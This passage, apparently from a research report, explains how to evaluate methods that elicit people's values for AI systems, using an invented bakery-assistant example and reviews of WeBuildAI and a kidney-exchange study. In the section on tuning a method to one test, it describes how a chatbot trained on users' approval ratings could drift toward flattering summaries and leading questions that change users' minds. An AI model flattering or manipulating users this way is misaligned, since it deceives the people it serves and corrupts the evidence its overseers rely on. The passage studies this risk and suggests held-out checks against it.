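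Fairness ratings partly reflect the procedure, which made a significant difference to them in 19 of the 27 Swedish experiments. But an average rating also depends on how many people got the outcome they wanted. Suppose owners who get the default they wanted rate the process 6.0 out of 7 and the others rate it 4.5. If 60 per cent of owners get what they wanted, the average is 5.4. If 80 per cent do, it is 5.7, even though the developer treated everyone the same way.

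Moral Graph Elicitation may have benefited from this effect. It drops the comparisons that divided people, and it showed participants a value that ranked below theirs next to the one that ranked above, so few of them would have felt that they had simply lost. These features may be good for settling disagreements, but they make it hard to tell whether people were rating how fair the method was or how mild the result was.

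The Meaning Alignment Institute points out that participants also judged the process alone, before it had any consequences, and expects satisfaction to fall once the graph has effects that some people dislike. The fall could be steep on a subject like abortion. Earlier research by Linda Skitka and others, which Esaiasson and colleagues discuss, suggests that a fair procedure matters little to people with a strong moral conviction about the outcome.

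Most of the Swedish participants were high-school students, and none of the decisions was about AI, so the size of the effect may differ for a chatbot's values. The adults showed the same pattern as the students.

### Whom to ask, and when

The easiest improvement is to ask about the process before anyone knows the result. The developer could explain to the five bakery owners that each has one vote and the majority sets the default, ask how fair they think this is, and ask again after the count. If the owners who lost now rate the vote as much less fair, they are probably reacting to the result, unless the count also revealed a fault in the procedure.

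To separate losers from winners, the developer has to record beforehand what each owner wants, as the Swedish researchers did. An overall figure can hide a lot of discontent. Suppose 89 per cent of a study's participants called the result fair, including all of the 70 per cent who got what they wanted. Then only (0.89 − 0.70) / 0.30, or 63 per cent, of the losers called it fair. Breaking the ratings down by political party, as the Meaning Alignment Institute did, is a partial substitute. Both Republicans and Democrats said they would trust the process to produce a wise version of ChatGPT, but that breakdown doesn't separate Republicans whose values lost from those whose values won.

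The developer should also ask people who took no part whether they see the process as legitimate. Participants are poor judges of whether the right people were consulted, since they were among those consulted. Ruth's staff, who also read the assistant's messages, might say the developer should have asked them. All 500 participants in the Moral Graph study were American, and Klingefjord and colleagues don't know how well the method would work in countries such as Nigeria or China, where people would also use the resulting model.

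*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) used outside judges to compare two constitutions, which are lists of written principles for an AI model to follow. An existing method inferred the first from people's choices between pairs of AI answers. The paper's own method produced the second from people's reasons for such choices and their general statements about how AI should behave. The judges were 51 people recruited online who read both constitutions and had contributed to neither. Forty preferred the second for governing AI in the United States, ten preferred the first, and one had no preference.

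Another 50 people rated single principles from the two lists, and the difference disappeared. On suitability for governing AI, the first constitution's principles averaged 4.44 out of 5 and the second's 4.39. On fairness, the first even scored slightly higher, 4.33 against 4.08. Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its principles. People who saw whole lists could notice what was missing, and one participant preferred the second because only it dealt with false information. Scores above 4 for both lists suggest that people approve of almost any sensible principle shown on its own, so a high rating for a single process or result is hard to interpret without a rival to compare it with.

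The judges' explanations suggest that people consider different things when asked about everyone rather than about themselves. Fairness came up in 13 explanations of which constitution should govern AI in general, but in only 7 of which one the judge personally preferred. Still, almost the same number of people chose the second constitution for both questions, 41 as their personal preference and 40 to govern AI.

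The rival process should differ from the process under test in as few ways as possible. Rahman and colleagues designed their comparison group so that only the conversation with the chatbot was missing. A legitimacy study could give everyone the same interview, then randomly assign them to two groups. One group's answers go to a vote, and the other group learns that the developer will pick the answers it likes best. If both groups give the process the same rating, people are rating the interview and ignoring what the developer does with their answers.

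Esaiasson and colleagues included an unfair procedure of this kind. In one experiment, the organisers either respected a class's first vote or forced the students to vote again, in favour of the side that had lost. Researchers who use a deliberately unfair process must tell participants the truth afterwards and must not use its result to make any real decision.

### Acceptance and accuracy

On one view, legitimacy ratings are no evidence that a method captured anyone's values. Suppose three of five owners want plain messages and two want gentle ones, but a software fault reverses every answer before the count. The assistant announces that gentle messages won 3–2. The three who wanted plain messages assume they were outvoted, the other two are pleased, and all five may call the vote fair. Neither their acceptance of the result nor their trust in the process would reveal the fault.

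Accuracy can reduce approval. Ruth would rather receive a vague statement that everyone can support than an accurate report that most owners disagree with her. Klingefjord and colleagues criticize the principles from Collective Constitutional AI for this kind of vagueness. One principle was to choose the response with "the most good qualities". Nobody would vote against that, but it gives the assistant no guidance about July. People's strong preference for fair procedures also leaves them open to manipulation, according to a warning by Robert MacCoun that Esaiasson and colleagues cite. For example, a developer could offer every customer a long, respectful interview and then ignore what they said.

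The opposing view is that acceptance is the right standard when people's values will govern a system they share. What the five owners want as a group depends on the combining rule, so there is no separate fact for a method to get right. Gabriel also argues that people who disagree about morality can't start by agreeing on who is right, so they need principles they can all regard as fair. Similarly, election officials defend a result by showing who could vote and how they counted the ballots, not by claiming to have measured the true will of the people.

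But an election with misprinted ballots isn't fair, even if no voter notices. A fair process has to correctly record what people said, so anyone who defends acceptance as the standard still needs the other tests to check the individual profiles. The ratings are useful for decisions that those tests can't settle, such as whom to include and how to combine their answers. Even with accurate profiles, the five owners would have to decide whether to count how many of them prefer each default or add up their points, preferably before the developer tells them which default each rule would produce.

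## Reaching a verdict when the tests conflict

The interview that bakery owners rate as fairest may also predict their choices worst. Even well-run tests can conflict like this, because a method can score well on any of the five tests for reasons other than accuracy. A developer who knows those reasons can often explain a conflict before deciding which result to act on.

### High scores for the wrong reasons

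A method can score well on stability by asking easy questions. Suppose Ruth picks message A over message B with probability *p*, and her weights never change. By the retest formula used earlier, her answers on two occasions match with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p). In the Bradley–Terry model, the information that one answer adds about her weight for plainness is:

information = p(1 − p) × (plainness of A − plainness of B)²

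Both formulas contain p(1 − p), so she answers least consistently on the pairs that reveal most about her weights. If *p* is 0.99, her answers match 98 per cent of the time and p(1 − p) is about 0.01. If *p* is 0.5, they match half the time and p(1 − p) is 0.25, so each answer gives about 25 times as much information. Boerstler and colleagues found the same conflict in their contested kidney cases. A fair comparison of two methods therefore needs equally hard questions for both.

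On the prediction test, a method can do well by modelling habits that the person would rather not have. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, show with a small example how a regular habit can contradict an equally regular wish. An investment costs 4 units of effort and returns 6 units one period later, and the person counts everything after today at half its value:

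Planned in advance: −(½ × 4) + (½ × 6) = +1

When the moment comes: −4 + (½ × 6) = −1

If reading a blunt message takes effort, Ruth will say in February that she wants March's news plain, then open the gentle version when it arrives. A method that learned only from her clicks would predict them well and report that she values gentle news. Beshears and colleagues cite a survey in which 70 per cent of American smokers said they wanted to quit. At one company, two thirds of the employees who answered a survey thought they were saving too little, and a third of those planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. A profile that predicted no change would have been right about nearly all of them but missed what they said they wanted.

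Endorsement tests favour vague profiles. Suppose one method gives Ruth vague statements that 95 per cent of bakers would accept, and she accepts 95 per cent of them. Another gives her specific statements, each of which only 30 per cent of bakers would accept, and she accepts 80 per cent. The vague profile scores higher, 0.95 to 0.80. Subtracting the other bakers' acceptance rate reverses the result, because the vague profile then scores 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 and the specific one scores 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. The same subtraction removes much of the effect of flattery, because other bakers also like flattering statements.

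Different methods agree most easily about broad traits. Imagine that a general liking for candour accounts for 20 per cent of the variance in each answer, and the particular situation accounts for the other 80 per cent. One answer from each of two methods, about different situations, would correlate at 0.20. But if the developer averages 20 such answers from each method, the averages correlate at:

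0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/20) = 0.83

Averaging has removed the differences between situations, so the developer knows no more than before about any single one. Su and colleagues found that interviews can also recover something of a person's personality type without predicting their decisions. A specific commitment may also show up in only one method, as timing did on Ruth's values card. A developer who kept only what showed up in every method would throw away what may matter most to Ruth.

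Legitimacy ratings can be high even when the records are wrong, as with the software fault that reversed every owner's answer without anyone noticing. A method with accurate records can also get low ratings if people object to how it gathers information. An assistant that secretly timed how long Ruth spent on each message and read her emails to her sister might predict her choices very well. She would still be right to object when she found out, and the accuracy of the predictions would hardly reassure her.

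### Tuning a method to one test

These side effects grow when a developer uses a test score as a target. Suppose the interviewing chatbot writes a summary of what Ruth values, she rates it, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce summaries with higher ratings. The training would reward more accurate summaries, but also vaguer or more flattering ones, because all of these would raise the ratings.

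Choosing summaries by their ratings can improve their charm more than their accuracy. Suppose a summary's rating is the sum of its accuracy and its charm, which vary independently from draft to draft and are normally distributed. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 and charm has a standard deviation of 2, then accuracy accounts for only 1² / (1² + 2²), or a fifth, of the improvement in ratings from choosing the highest-rated drafts. The real proportions are unknown, but charm probably varies a lot, because rewording a summary is much easier than understanding somebody better.

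Training could also produce a chatbot that changes Ruth's mind instead of correcting its summary. If leading questions make her more likely to approve the summary, the training will reinforce leading questions. After the interview, she might sincerely endorse a summary she would have rejected before it.

Developers can spoil the other tests in similar ways. Dropping every question that people answer inconsistently raises stability, and showing people their earlier answers before they use a second method raises agreement. Training on clicks improves predictions of clicks, including the ones people regret.

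The best protection is to keep at least one test out of the tuning. If the developer trained the chatbot on approval, a recognition test and held-out choices can show whether the profiles got better or only more pleasant. The developer should run this final check on new people, and only once, because repeatedly adjusting the chatbot until it passes would turn the check into another target. A bad score is informative even on a test the developer tuned for, because if people still reject the summaries after that training, something is badly wrong with the summaries.

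### Which evidence should prevail

Economists face a similar conflict when people's choices seem to go against their own interests. *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, a 2020 article by the legal scholar Sunstein, describes a growing body of work on whether deferring to people's choices is compatible with findings about human error.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2008) stay closest to choices. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, they separate the options in front of a person from the conditions of the choice, such as its timing, the default or the order of the list. They count *x* as better than *y* for someone only if that person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, under any of the conditions the analyst accepts as relevant. They prove that this relation has no cycles, and that no other rule that respects every accepted choice can rank more pairs of options.

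Suppose Ruth's options are a plain message, a gentle one, or silence until she asks. She picks the plain message in the mornings and the gentle one in the evenings, but she never picks silence when either message is available. By Bernheim and Rangel's rule, both messages are better for her than silence, and neither is better than the other. So the assistant should tell her in March, even though her choices between the two messages conflict.

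The rule becomes more decisive if the analyst can exclude some choices, and Bernheim and Rangel would exclude those in which people misunderstood their options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. This doesn't show that the visitors want to be hit by a car. If Ruth opened the gentle message because she thought it contained the full forecast, the developer can exclude that choice. But if she knew what was in the message and regretted opening it the next day, the choice should still count.

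Asking Ruth which of her choices to go by doesn't solve the problem either. Bernheim and Rangel observe that a choice between choices is another choice, made at a particular time and under particular conditions. If she answers before the message arrives, she answers from a distance, as she did in February, so it would be unsurprising if she sided with her February choice. This is a good reason not to let endorsement automatically decide the verdict when it conflicts with prediction.

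Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that their approach settles very little when people's choices conflict severely. Random slips make this worse, because a single contrary choice is enough to remove a ranking. If Ruth always prefers plain messages but slips 10 per cent of the time, she has only a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) of making 20 choices without a slip. Bernheim and Rangel prove that small anomalies do little harm, but by this they mean choices that are always close to the best option, not occasional large mistakes. A developer could exclude the slips only after identifying which choices they were.

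Sunstein gives more weight to the person's own judgement. He and the economist Richard Thaler advocate nudges, which steer people towards an option without removing the others. They say nudges should aim to make people better off "as judged by themselves". *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'* (Sunstein, 2017) divides the cases into three groups. In the first, people know what they want and need help to get it, like a heart patient who is glad of text messages reminding him to take his medicine. In the second, people know they have a problem with self-control, like a smoker who wishes he had never started. In the third, the nudge itself creates the preference. For example, Mary prefers the cheap health plan she was given by default, but she would have preferred a more expensive plan with better cover if that had been the default.

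If Ruth said before the interview that she wanted blunt warnings, and still says so afterwards, the developer has good reason to trust what she says over her evening clicks. If she is like Mary, she would endorse whichever profile she got, so the developer can't use her endorsement to choose between profiles. Sunstein replies that the criterion still rules out results that people dislike once they have them. To choose among the rest, he would investigate people's welfare directly or look at what informed people pick when they have to make an active choice.

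The economist Robert Sugden doubts that even this much works. *'Better off, as judged by themselves'* (Sugden, 2017) discusses Sunstein's example of Thomas, who agrees to an operation after his doctor stresses what he could lose without it, but would have refused if the doctor had stressed the risks. Sunstein describes Thomas as content either way. Sugden points out that Thomas may read a website with the opposite emphasis just before the operation and wish he had refused. A judgement that changes with the context can't determine which context is right. Similarly, Ruth might endorse candour after an interview about her landlord and gentleness after one about her sister.

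They also disagree about how common self-control problems are. Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online, and 70 per cent agreed that they had some issue of self-control. Sugden objects that the question began with "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge, and that it covered any issue, however small, in any part of life. He would rather count how many people use devices that restrict their own choices, such as a button that locks online gamblers out of their accounts. Ruth's developer can use this idea by offering a setting that hides the gentle version of any financial warning. If Ruth switches it on and leaves it on, her behaviour gives some support to her stated wish.

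Beshears and colleagues would combine several kinds of evidence. They distinguish the preferences that explain what people do from the preferences that represent their actual interests. They warn that the two may differ when a choice is passive or complex, when the person has little experience of it, when someone is marketing one of the options, or when the costs and benefits fall at different times. Passive choices are especially poor evidence. At four companies, 25 to 43 per cent of new employees had joined the retirement plan after six months if they had to sign up, compared with 86 to 96 per cent if the company enrolled them automatically.

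All five warnings could apply to Ruth's March message. She may read whichever version comes first, the forecast is complicated, and the bakery has never come close to running out of cash. The company that sells the assistant may profit if she enjoys its messages. She feels the unpleasantness today and benefits later.

When choices are suspect, Beshears and colleagues suggest looking at other evidence, including decisions made without a default, choices made after long experience, what people say they want, and the choices of people with relevant training. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, which suggests that many of the early fees result from mistakes. Beshears and colleagues want governments to give advice only when the various measures tend to agree, to leave people free to ignore it, and to stay out when the measures conflict.

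Sugden's criticism applies to this position too. He denies that psychology supports the idea of a stable inner preference that errors distort. If he is right, there may be no underlying preference for an analyst to recover from conflicting measures. The advice to act only when measures coincide still holds up fairly well, because Sugden accepts that some preferences don't depend on context, and the measures should agree on those. But not acting is harder for an assistant than for a government. The assistant has to write to Ruth in some tone, since silence is the only option she never chose.

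Boerstler and colleagues add that people's answers should have to be more stable when the stakes are higher. Someone who wavers between a candy bar and a piece of fruit can choose differently on different days without much harm. But a hospital shouldn't allocate a kidney based on a passing mood, so they argue that policies on such matters shouldn't rely on studies that never checked whether people's answers change.

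A method can sometimes meet a stricter standard by asking people more often. If Ruth departs from her usual answer 13 per cent of the time, and each departure is independent of the others, the majority of three answers will depart from it less than 5 per cent of the time. Repeating the question doesn't help if she is changing her mind. A more serious difficulty is that high-stakes decisions are often close calls, where people's answers are least stable. A strict standard could rule out every method for these decisions, and someone would still have to choose which patient gets the kidney. The doctors or the developer would then use their own judgement in place of the public's, although nobody may have tested whether it is any more stable.

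### Minimum scores or a weighted total

None of these positions ranks the five tests in a fixed order, so the developer still needs a rule for turning the scores into a decision. One option is to set a minimum score for each test and reject any method that falls short on any of them. The other is to use a weighted sum of the scores.

Minimum scores prevent a high score on one test from making up for a disqualifying score on another. A profile that predicts Ruth's choices no better than the majority answer does can't support a claim about her choices, however stable it is. But strict cut-offs exaggerate small differences, since a method that scores 0.59 may be as good as one that scores 0.61. They also reject some good methods by chance. If a good method has a 90 per cent chance of passing each test, and the results are independent, it has only a 59 per cent chance of passing all five (0.9⁵).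 With two tests, the chance is 81 per cent. This is a good reason to set minimums only for the tests that the earlier table marks as necessary for the claim.

A weighted total uses all the evidence, and narrowly missing the threshold on one test changes it only slightly. It needs scores on a common scale, because an average fairness rating of 4.2 out of 5 may be unremarkable, while 15% of the possible gain in prediction is very little. The weights are also a matter of judgement, and a developer who picks them after seeing the results can often make their preferred method win.

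It makes sense to combine the two rules by first rejecting methods that miss the minimum on any necessary test, then ranking the rest by a weighted total of their scores on the supporting tests. The developer should write down the minimums and weights before collecting any data, and treat a result just below a minimum as a reason to collect more data.

### Two methods and three uses

Suppose the developer tries two methods on 200 bakery owners. One fits weights to their choices between pairs of messages, and the other is an interview that ends with a values card. On each test, a score of 0 is the result expected with no information about the person, or from a process that ignores people's answers, and 1 is the best achievable result. All the figures are invented.

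| Test | Measure | Message pairs | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Match between two sittings, corrected for chance | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Prediction | Share of the possible gain, on choices people stand by | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Endorsement | Estimated share of people who recognise their own profile | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Agreement | Correlation with a questionnaire, corrected for random error | 0.45 | 0.50 |
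| Legitimacy | Fairness rating, rescaled | 0.35 | 0.75 |

With equal weights, the interview scores higher, 0.51 to 0.47, regardless of how the developer plans to use the profiles. Setting minimum scores for each use gives different verdicts for different uses.

An assistant that writes Ruth's monthly reports needs a choice claim, about which version of a new message she would pick and stand by. This claim requires stability and prediction, for which the developer has set minimums of 0.60 and 0.30. The message pairs meet both minimums. The interview falls just short on stability, which could be chance, but it reaches only half the minimum for prediction. The low endorsement score for the message pairs doesn't disqualify them, because people can fail to recognise weights that describe their choices well.

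The stakes are higher for the warning that the bakery will run out of cash, so the developer raises the minimum for stability to 0.90, which neither method reaches. The assistant can't ask Ruth in March how she would like to hear bad news, because the question would reveal the news. She has to make that choice when she sets up the assistant.

The verdict reverses for a public rulebook on how a model should break bad news to everyone. The rulebook requires a claim about the group's values, so legitimacy is necessary. The rulebook also depends on what each participant would stand by, so the developer adds a minimum for endorsement. With minimums of 0.60 for legitimacy and 0.50 for endorsement, the interview passes and the message pairs fail both. The interview's poor predictions matter much less because nobody will use the rulebook to predict which message a particular person will open.

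If the developer is surveying the population to publish the share of bakery owners who prefer plain messages, it doesn't need an accurate profile of any particular owner, so random slips do limited damage. If 70 per cent of owners prefer plain messages and each answer has a 13 per cent chance of being wrong, about 65 per cent of answers will favour plain messages (0.70 × 0.87 + 0.30 × 0.13). That is still a clear majority, and the developer can easily correct the figure if it knows the slip rate.

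A constant bias is more serious, and the correlations in the table can't detect it. Suppose 58 per cent of owners prefer plain messages according to the message pairs, 68 per cent according to the questionnaire and 79 per cent according to the interviews. Surveying more owners wouldn't close this 21-point gap. The results can't support an exact figure, but all three support the weaker claim that most owners prefer plain messages, so the developer can publish that claim along with the range.

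A weighted total could have produced some of these verdicts. With weights of 0.3 for stability, 0.4 for prediction and 0.1 for each of the others, the message pairs score higher for the monthly reports, by 0.545 to 0.41. But one total will nearly always be higher than the other, so choosing by the higher total alone would also have picked a method for the cash warning, where neither was good enough. A weighted total is also easier to manipulate. If the developer made the interview questions easier and the interview's stability rose from 0.55 to 0.80, its equally weighted average would rise from 0.51 to 0.56, even though it would still predict Ruth's choices just as badly.

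## Which tests AI projects have run

Most AI projects have run only one or two of the five tests. One of the oldest, *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), came closest to running all five. The researchers spent a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that passes surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. They wanted an algorithm that would suggest who should get each donation. Donors, recipient organisations, volunteer drivers and staff each built a model of their own judgement, and the models then voted on their behalf.

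In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues asked much less of each participant, who chose between kidney patients in a single online survey. The researchers then tried out the resulting weights in simulations.

The table compares these two projects with eight from earlier sections. A control is a comparison that could show that a good score is meaningless, such as a baseline in a prediction test or a rival profile in an endorsement test.

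| Project | Stability | Prediction | Endorsement | Agreement across methods | Legitimacy ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Without control | Not reported |
| *WeBuildAI* | Not reported | Without control | With control | Without control | Without control |
| Freedman and colleagues | Not reported | No unused pairs | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
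| Li and colleagues | Not reported | With control | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Klingefjord and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | Without control | Not reported | With control |
| Park and colleagues | Without control | With control | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Boerstler and colleagues | With control | Unclear | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
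| Huang and colleagues | Without control | Not reported | Not reported | Without control | Not reported |
| Yun and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | With control | Without control | Not reported |
| Su and colleagues | Not reported | With control | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The entry is "unclear" because Boerstler and colleagues report the accuracy of their models, 91 per cent in one study and 89 per cent in the other, but don't say in the main text whether they measured it on choices they hadn't used to fit the models.

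These ten projects are not a random sample, so the counts can't be generalized to the field. Boerstler and colleagues set out to test stability, so the share of all projects that check it is probably lower than the three in ten here. The table also omits several well-known projects: PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots and their ratings of the answers; generative social choice, which uses language models to write statements that represent a group; the Habermas Machine, Google DeepMind's system for drafting statements that a divided group can accept; and OpenAI's projects on public input.

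The projects ran 16 of the 50 possible tests, and seven of those had a control. Prediction and agreement were the most common tests, with four projects each. None of the projects that compared methods used a control. Only two projects collected legitimacy ratings. None of the three projects that tested endorsement asked people the same questions again, so we don't know whether participants would have approved the same profile a week later.

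The target claim determines which tests a project needs, so a missing test isn't always a fault. Klingefjord and colleagues make a claim about a group, and they collected legitimacy ratings and compared them with ratings of another process. Li and colleagues make a choice claim, which requires testing stability as well as prediction, but they report only prediction. The missing stability test matters more in *WeBuildAI*, because the fitted models keep voting for participants after the elicitation ends.

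### Models that vote for people

In the first session of *WeBuildAI*, each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation. The options differed in factors such as travel time, the number of people served, local poverty and weeks since the last donation. The researchers used the answers to fit a model that weighted these factors. In a second session, participants could write their own scoring rule by assigning points to each factor. Thirteen participants then answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain the fitted model.

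Before the third session, participants answered 50 new questions, which served as held-out choices. Across the 14 people with complete results, the fitted models predicted 83 per cent of answers on average and the hand-written rules 78 per cent. Individual results varied a lot. One volunteer's fitted model predicted 56 per cent of her answers, barely better than a coin flip, while her own rule predicted 80 per cent.

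Everyone answered the same 50 questions, so the researchers could have calculated how often each person gave the same answer as the majority of the other participants. They don't report this baseline alongside the accuracies, so readers can't tell from the 83 per cent how much the individual models added.

The endorsement test was stricter than most. A researcher spent 60 to 90 minutes with each participant going through graphs of the two models, labeled only X and Y. The participant then chose the model that better represented their thinking. Of the 15 participants who got this far, ten chose the fitted model and five their own rule.

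But participants had already seen every case in which a model got their answer wrong. Of the 14 people with complete results, the fitted model had predicted better for ten, the rule had predicted better for three, and one was a tie. One of the ten, who ran a shelter and food pantry, still chose his own rule, although it had matched 76 per cent of his answers and the fitted model had matched 90 per cent. The fitted model had predicted better for nine others, and nine of the 14 people chose it. These totals are consistent with everyone else choosing whichever model had made fewer mistakes, but they don't prove it. The endorsement test may therefore have largely repeated the prediction test.

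The man who chose the less accurate model did so because he thought policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case decisions, and he trusted neither his own answers to the pairwise comparisons nor the model built from them. *WeBuildAI* accepted his choice. That was correct if the model was supposed to state what he would stand by, but not if it was supposed to predict his decisions.

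The researchers didn't ask the same questions twice to measure stability, but their prediction results put a rough floor under it. If someone picks an option with probability *p*, no model can expect to predict that choice more often than the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. An average accuracy of 0.83 therefore implies that people's answers on two occasions would match at least this often, on average:

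1 − 2 × 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.72

This assumes that the probabilities stay the same and that the two answers are independent. The floor is low, and the small sample makes it uncertain, but a developer who can accurately predict answers to new questions already knows that the answers aren't mostly noise.

An ordinary retest would have been hard to interpret here because the process was meant to change people's answers. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones. When she wrote her rule, she decided that size shouldn't matter, then used the new pairs to see whether she could stick to that. Comparing her first and last answers would have made this change look like instability, so a fair test would have had to start after she finished revising.

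Lee and colleagues also report that participants trusted the finished algorithm and saw it as fair, but they didn't compare it with another process. The people who eat the donated food took no part. The researchers explain that recipient organisations don't usually tell clients where the food came from, and that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for the clients. Staff of the organisations spoke for them instead. The ratings therefore come from people who were consulted, and the clients, who had the most at stake, had no chance to object.

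### Weights that only break ties

In a kidney exchange, each patient has a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible, and an algorithm looks for swaps among the pairs. Freedman and colleagues kept the usual rule that the exchange should carry out as many transplants as possible. They used public judgements only to choose between sets of swaps that would help the same number of patients.

The researchers let participants choose the features, which reduces the risk of leaving out something people care about. One hundred people each named four features that an allocation policy should consider and four that it should not. Among the features to consider, age came up 80 times, health-related behaviour 53 times and general health 44 times. Having dependents came up only 18 times, so the researchers dropped it. They acknowledge that an open question records only what occurs to people at that moment,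 and that participants probably named age more often because it was the example given.

Another 289 people then chose between invented patients who were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily, and either had skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. These features give eight kinds of patient and 28 pairs, and everyone judged each pair once. Half the participants saw each pair in the reverse order. This protects the group's result from a habit of picking the top option, but it doesn't show whether any one person's choice depended on the order.

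The most useful check came from the later simulations, where the exact weights hardly affected who got a kidney, provided that the eight kinds of patient stayed in the same order. A modest error in a weight would therefore do no harm unless it moved one kind of patient past another, so a developer needs the order in a profile to be stable. If Ruth's assistant can only choose between a plain message and a gentle one, small changes in her weights matter only when they change which message comes first.

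The simulations also showed that a wrong priority order would hurt patients with certain blood-type combinations. These patients are the hardest to match, so they depend most on how the algorithm breaks ties, and the weights changed their chances of being matched considerably compared with no priorities. A stability figure averaged over all patients would hide this effect.

Freedman and colleagues describe their study as a proof of concept and say real use would require doctors, policymakers and participants in the exchange to help set the weights. The missing tests therefore matter less than they would in a working system, but they would become a serious problem if somebody adopted the weights as they stand.

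### Are surveys almost always given only once?

Boerstler and colleagues write that AI researchers "almost always administer surveys to stakeholders only once". They give examples of such surveys, including the kidney exchange study, but no count to support "almost always".

A literature review might supply a count of repeated surveys, but *From Preference Elicitation to Participatory ML* (Feffer, Skirpan and colleagues, 2023) was not meant to provide one. It compared methods for involving people without technical training and proposed ten axes for judging the quality of their participation. The review is also not fully independent of the claim, since Hoda Heidari co-wrote both papers. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found enormous variation among approaches to participation, which is a reason to be wary of any general statement about them.

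Seven of the ten projects in the table report no retest. This is consistent with the claim that projects survey people only once, but the sample is too small and selective to prove it. Participants in *WeBuildAI* came back for four or five sessions over a year, but the published procedure never shows the same person the same pair twice to see whether the answer changes. Yun and colleagues likewise followed people's chats for weeks but measured their values with the questionnaire once. The claim is probably right if it means that projects don't repeat the same questions, but too strong if it means that they hold only one session with each person.

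Someone could check a random sample of published projects in a few days and record whether each one repeated a question to the same person. If three of 60 had done so, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share would be about 1 to 14 per cent, which would be enough to say that projects almost always skip this test.

### Why some tests are rare

Paying participants would have been a small part of the cost of the missing retests. Freedman and colleagues paid $1 for each set of 28 choices, so inviting all 289 people back at the same rate would have added at most $289, apart from any fees. Repeating half a dozen pairs later in the same survey would have cost even less. Boerstler and colleagues did this in their second study, showing each repeated pair twice in every session.

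Losing participants is a bigger problem. Only 17 of the 30 people in Boerstler and colleagues' first study answered every question in all ten sessions, and only 29 of the 82 in their second did. In *WeBuildAI*, eight of the 23 participants left early because their schedules or jobs changed. A project that needs everyone to return ends up with fewer people, and those who return may be more careful than those who don't. Waiting to retest people also delays publication, and disappointing results would weaken the rest of the paper.

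Good endorsement tests take researchers' time. In *WeBuildAI*, a researcher sat with each participant for more than an hour, which is feasible for 15 people but hardly for 500. Larger projects tend to ask a question at the end of an online survey instead, because it takes almost no time, and they usually don't show participants a rival profile for comparison.

Online samples also make some tests easier to run than others. Researchers can test prediction without contacting anyone again by putting held-out questions at the end of the same sitting, as Li and colleagues and Su and colleagues did. Testing whether two methods draw the same preferences from one person takes more planning, because that person has to use both. Li and colleagues tried six ways of asking people about their preferences, but gave each to a separate group of 19 to 31 people per topic, so they could compare the methods'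 average accuracy but couldn't run this test.

The developers of a method usually evaluate it themselves and choose which tests to run. This needn't involve dishonesty. Someone who has built an interview to make people feel represented will naturally ask whether they felt represented, but may not think to ask whether their answers predict anything. Outsiders have different concerns. For example, Bigman and Gray, who had no part in the Moral Machine, found that adding an option to treat everyone equally changed its results.

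But developers aren't always lenient. Jana Schaich Borg, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Vincent Conitzer, three of the five people behind the kidney exchange study, later helped run the ten-session experiment that questioned its central assumption. They may have found it easier to be strict because stability was the subject of the new paper. When a paper introduces a method, a retest can only confirm what readers already assume or cast doubt on the main result.

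Prediction against a proper baseline is the test that has advanced most recently, at least for models that imitate individuals. In their 2026 study, Su and colleagues cite several others from the same year. One, a preregistered study, found that models built from adaptive AI interviews were no more accurate than models built from fixed questionnaires. Another found that richer information about people mostly helped a model reproduce the average answer to each question and did little to help it tell individuals apart. Su and colleagues also note that recent studies recommend the majority answer as the baseline. They have released the transcripts of participants who consented, along with all the predictions, so other researchers can check their analysis or try a better model on the same people.

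No similar standard seems to have emerged for the other four tests. One reason may be that researchers can repeatedly score predictions as right or wrong using old data, while an endorsement test or a legitimacy survey needs new participants every time.

### Do group results need steady individuals?

Developers who want a rule for a whole group can reasonably defend skipping the retest. They need to know what bakery owners think on average, not what Ruth thinks, and owners who accidentally answer too high will be offset by others who answer too low. Boerstler and colleagues mention this use of averaging to smooth out unstable answers, a common practice in research that pools many people's judgements.

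The defence works for random errors. Suppose each person's answer contains a random error with a standard deviation of σ, and the method also moves everyone's answer by the same amount *b*. The typical error in the average of *n* people, leaving aside whether they represent the population, is:

typical error = √(b² + σ²/n)

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, conversations with chatbots moved people's scores by roughly 0.4 points on a six-point scale, so that is a realistic size for *b*. Let σ be 0.8 points, an invented figure.

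| People | Random error in the average | Shared bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The bias already equals the random error in a group of four, so researchers surveying almost any group should worry more about how their method affects everyone's answers than about random error. Retesting the same people wouldn't reveal this bias if both sittings used the same chatbot. Comparing methods would reveal it if the second method didn't share the bias, but none of the ten projects ran this comparison with a control.

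Voting has a further complication. Equally common slips only narrowed the majority in the earlier survey of bakery owners, but the result can reverse if one side slips more than the other. Suppose 55 per cent of owners prefer plain messages but pick the wrong one 20 per cent of the time, perhaps because they answer in a hurry, while the others are wrong 5 per cent of the time. The recorded share for plain messages is then:

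0.55 × 0.80 + 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.46

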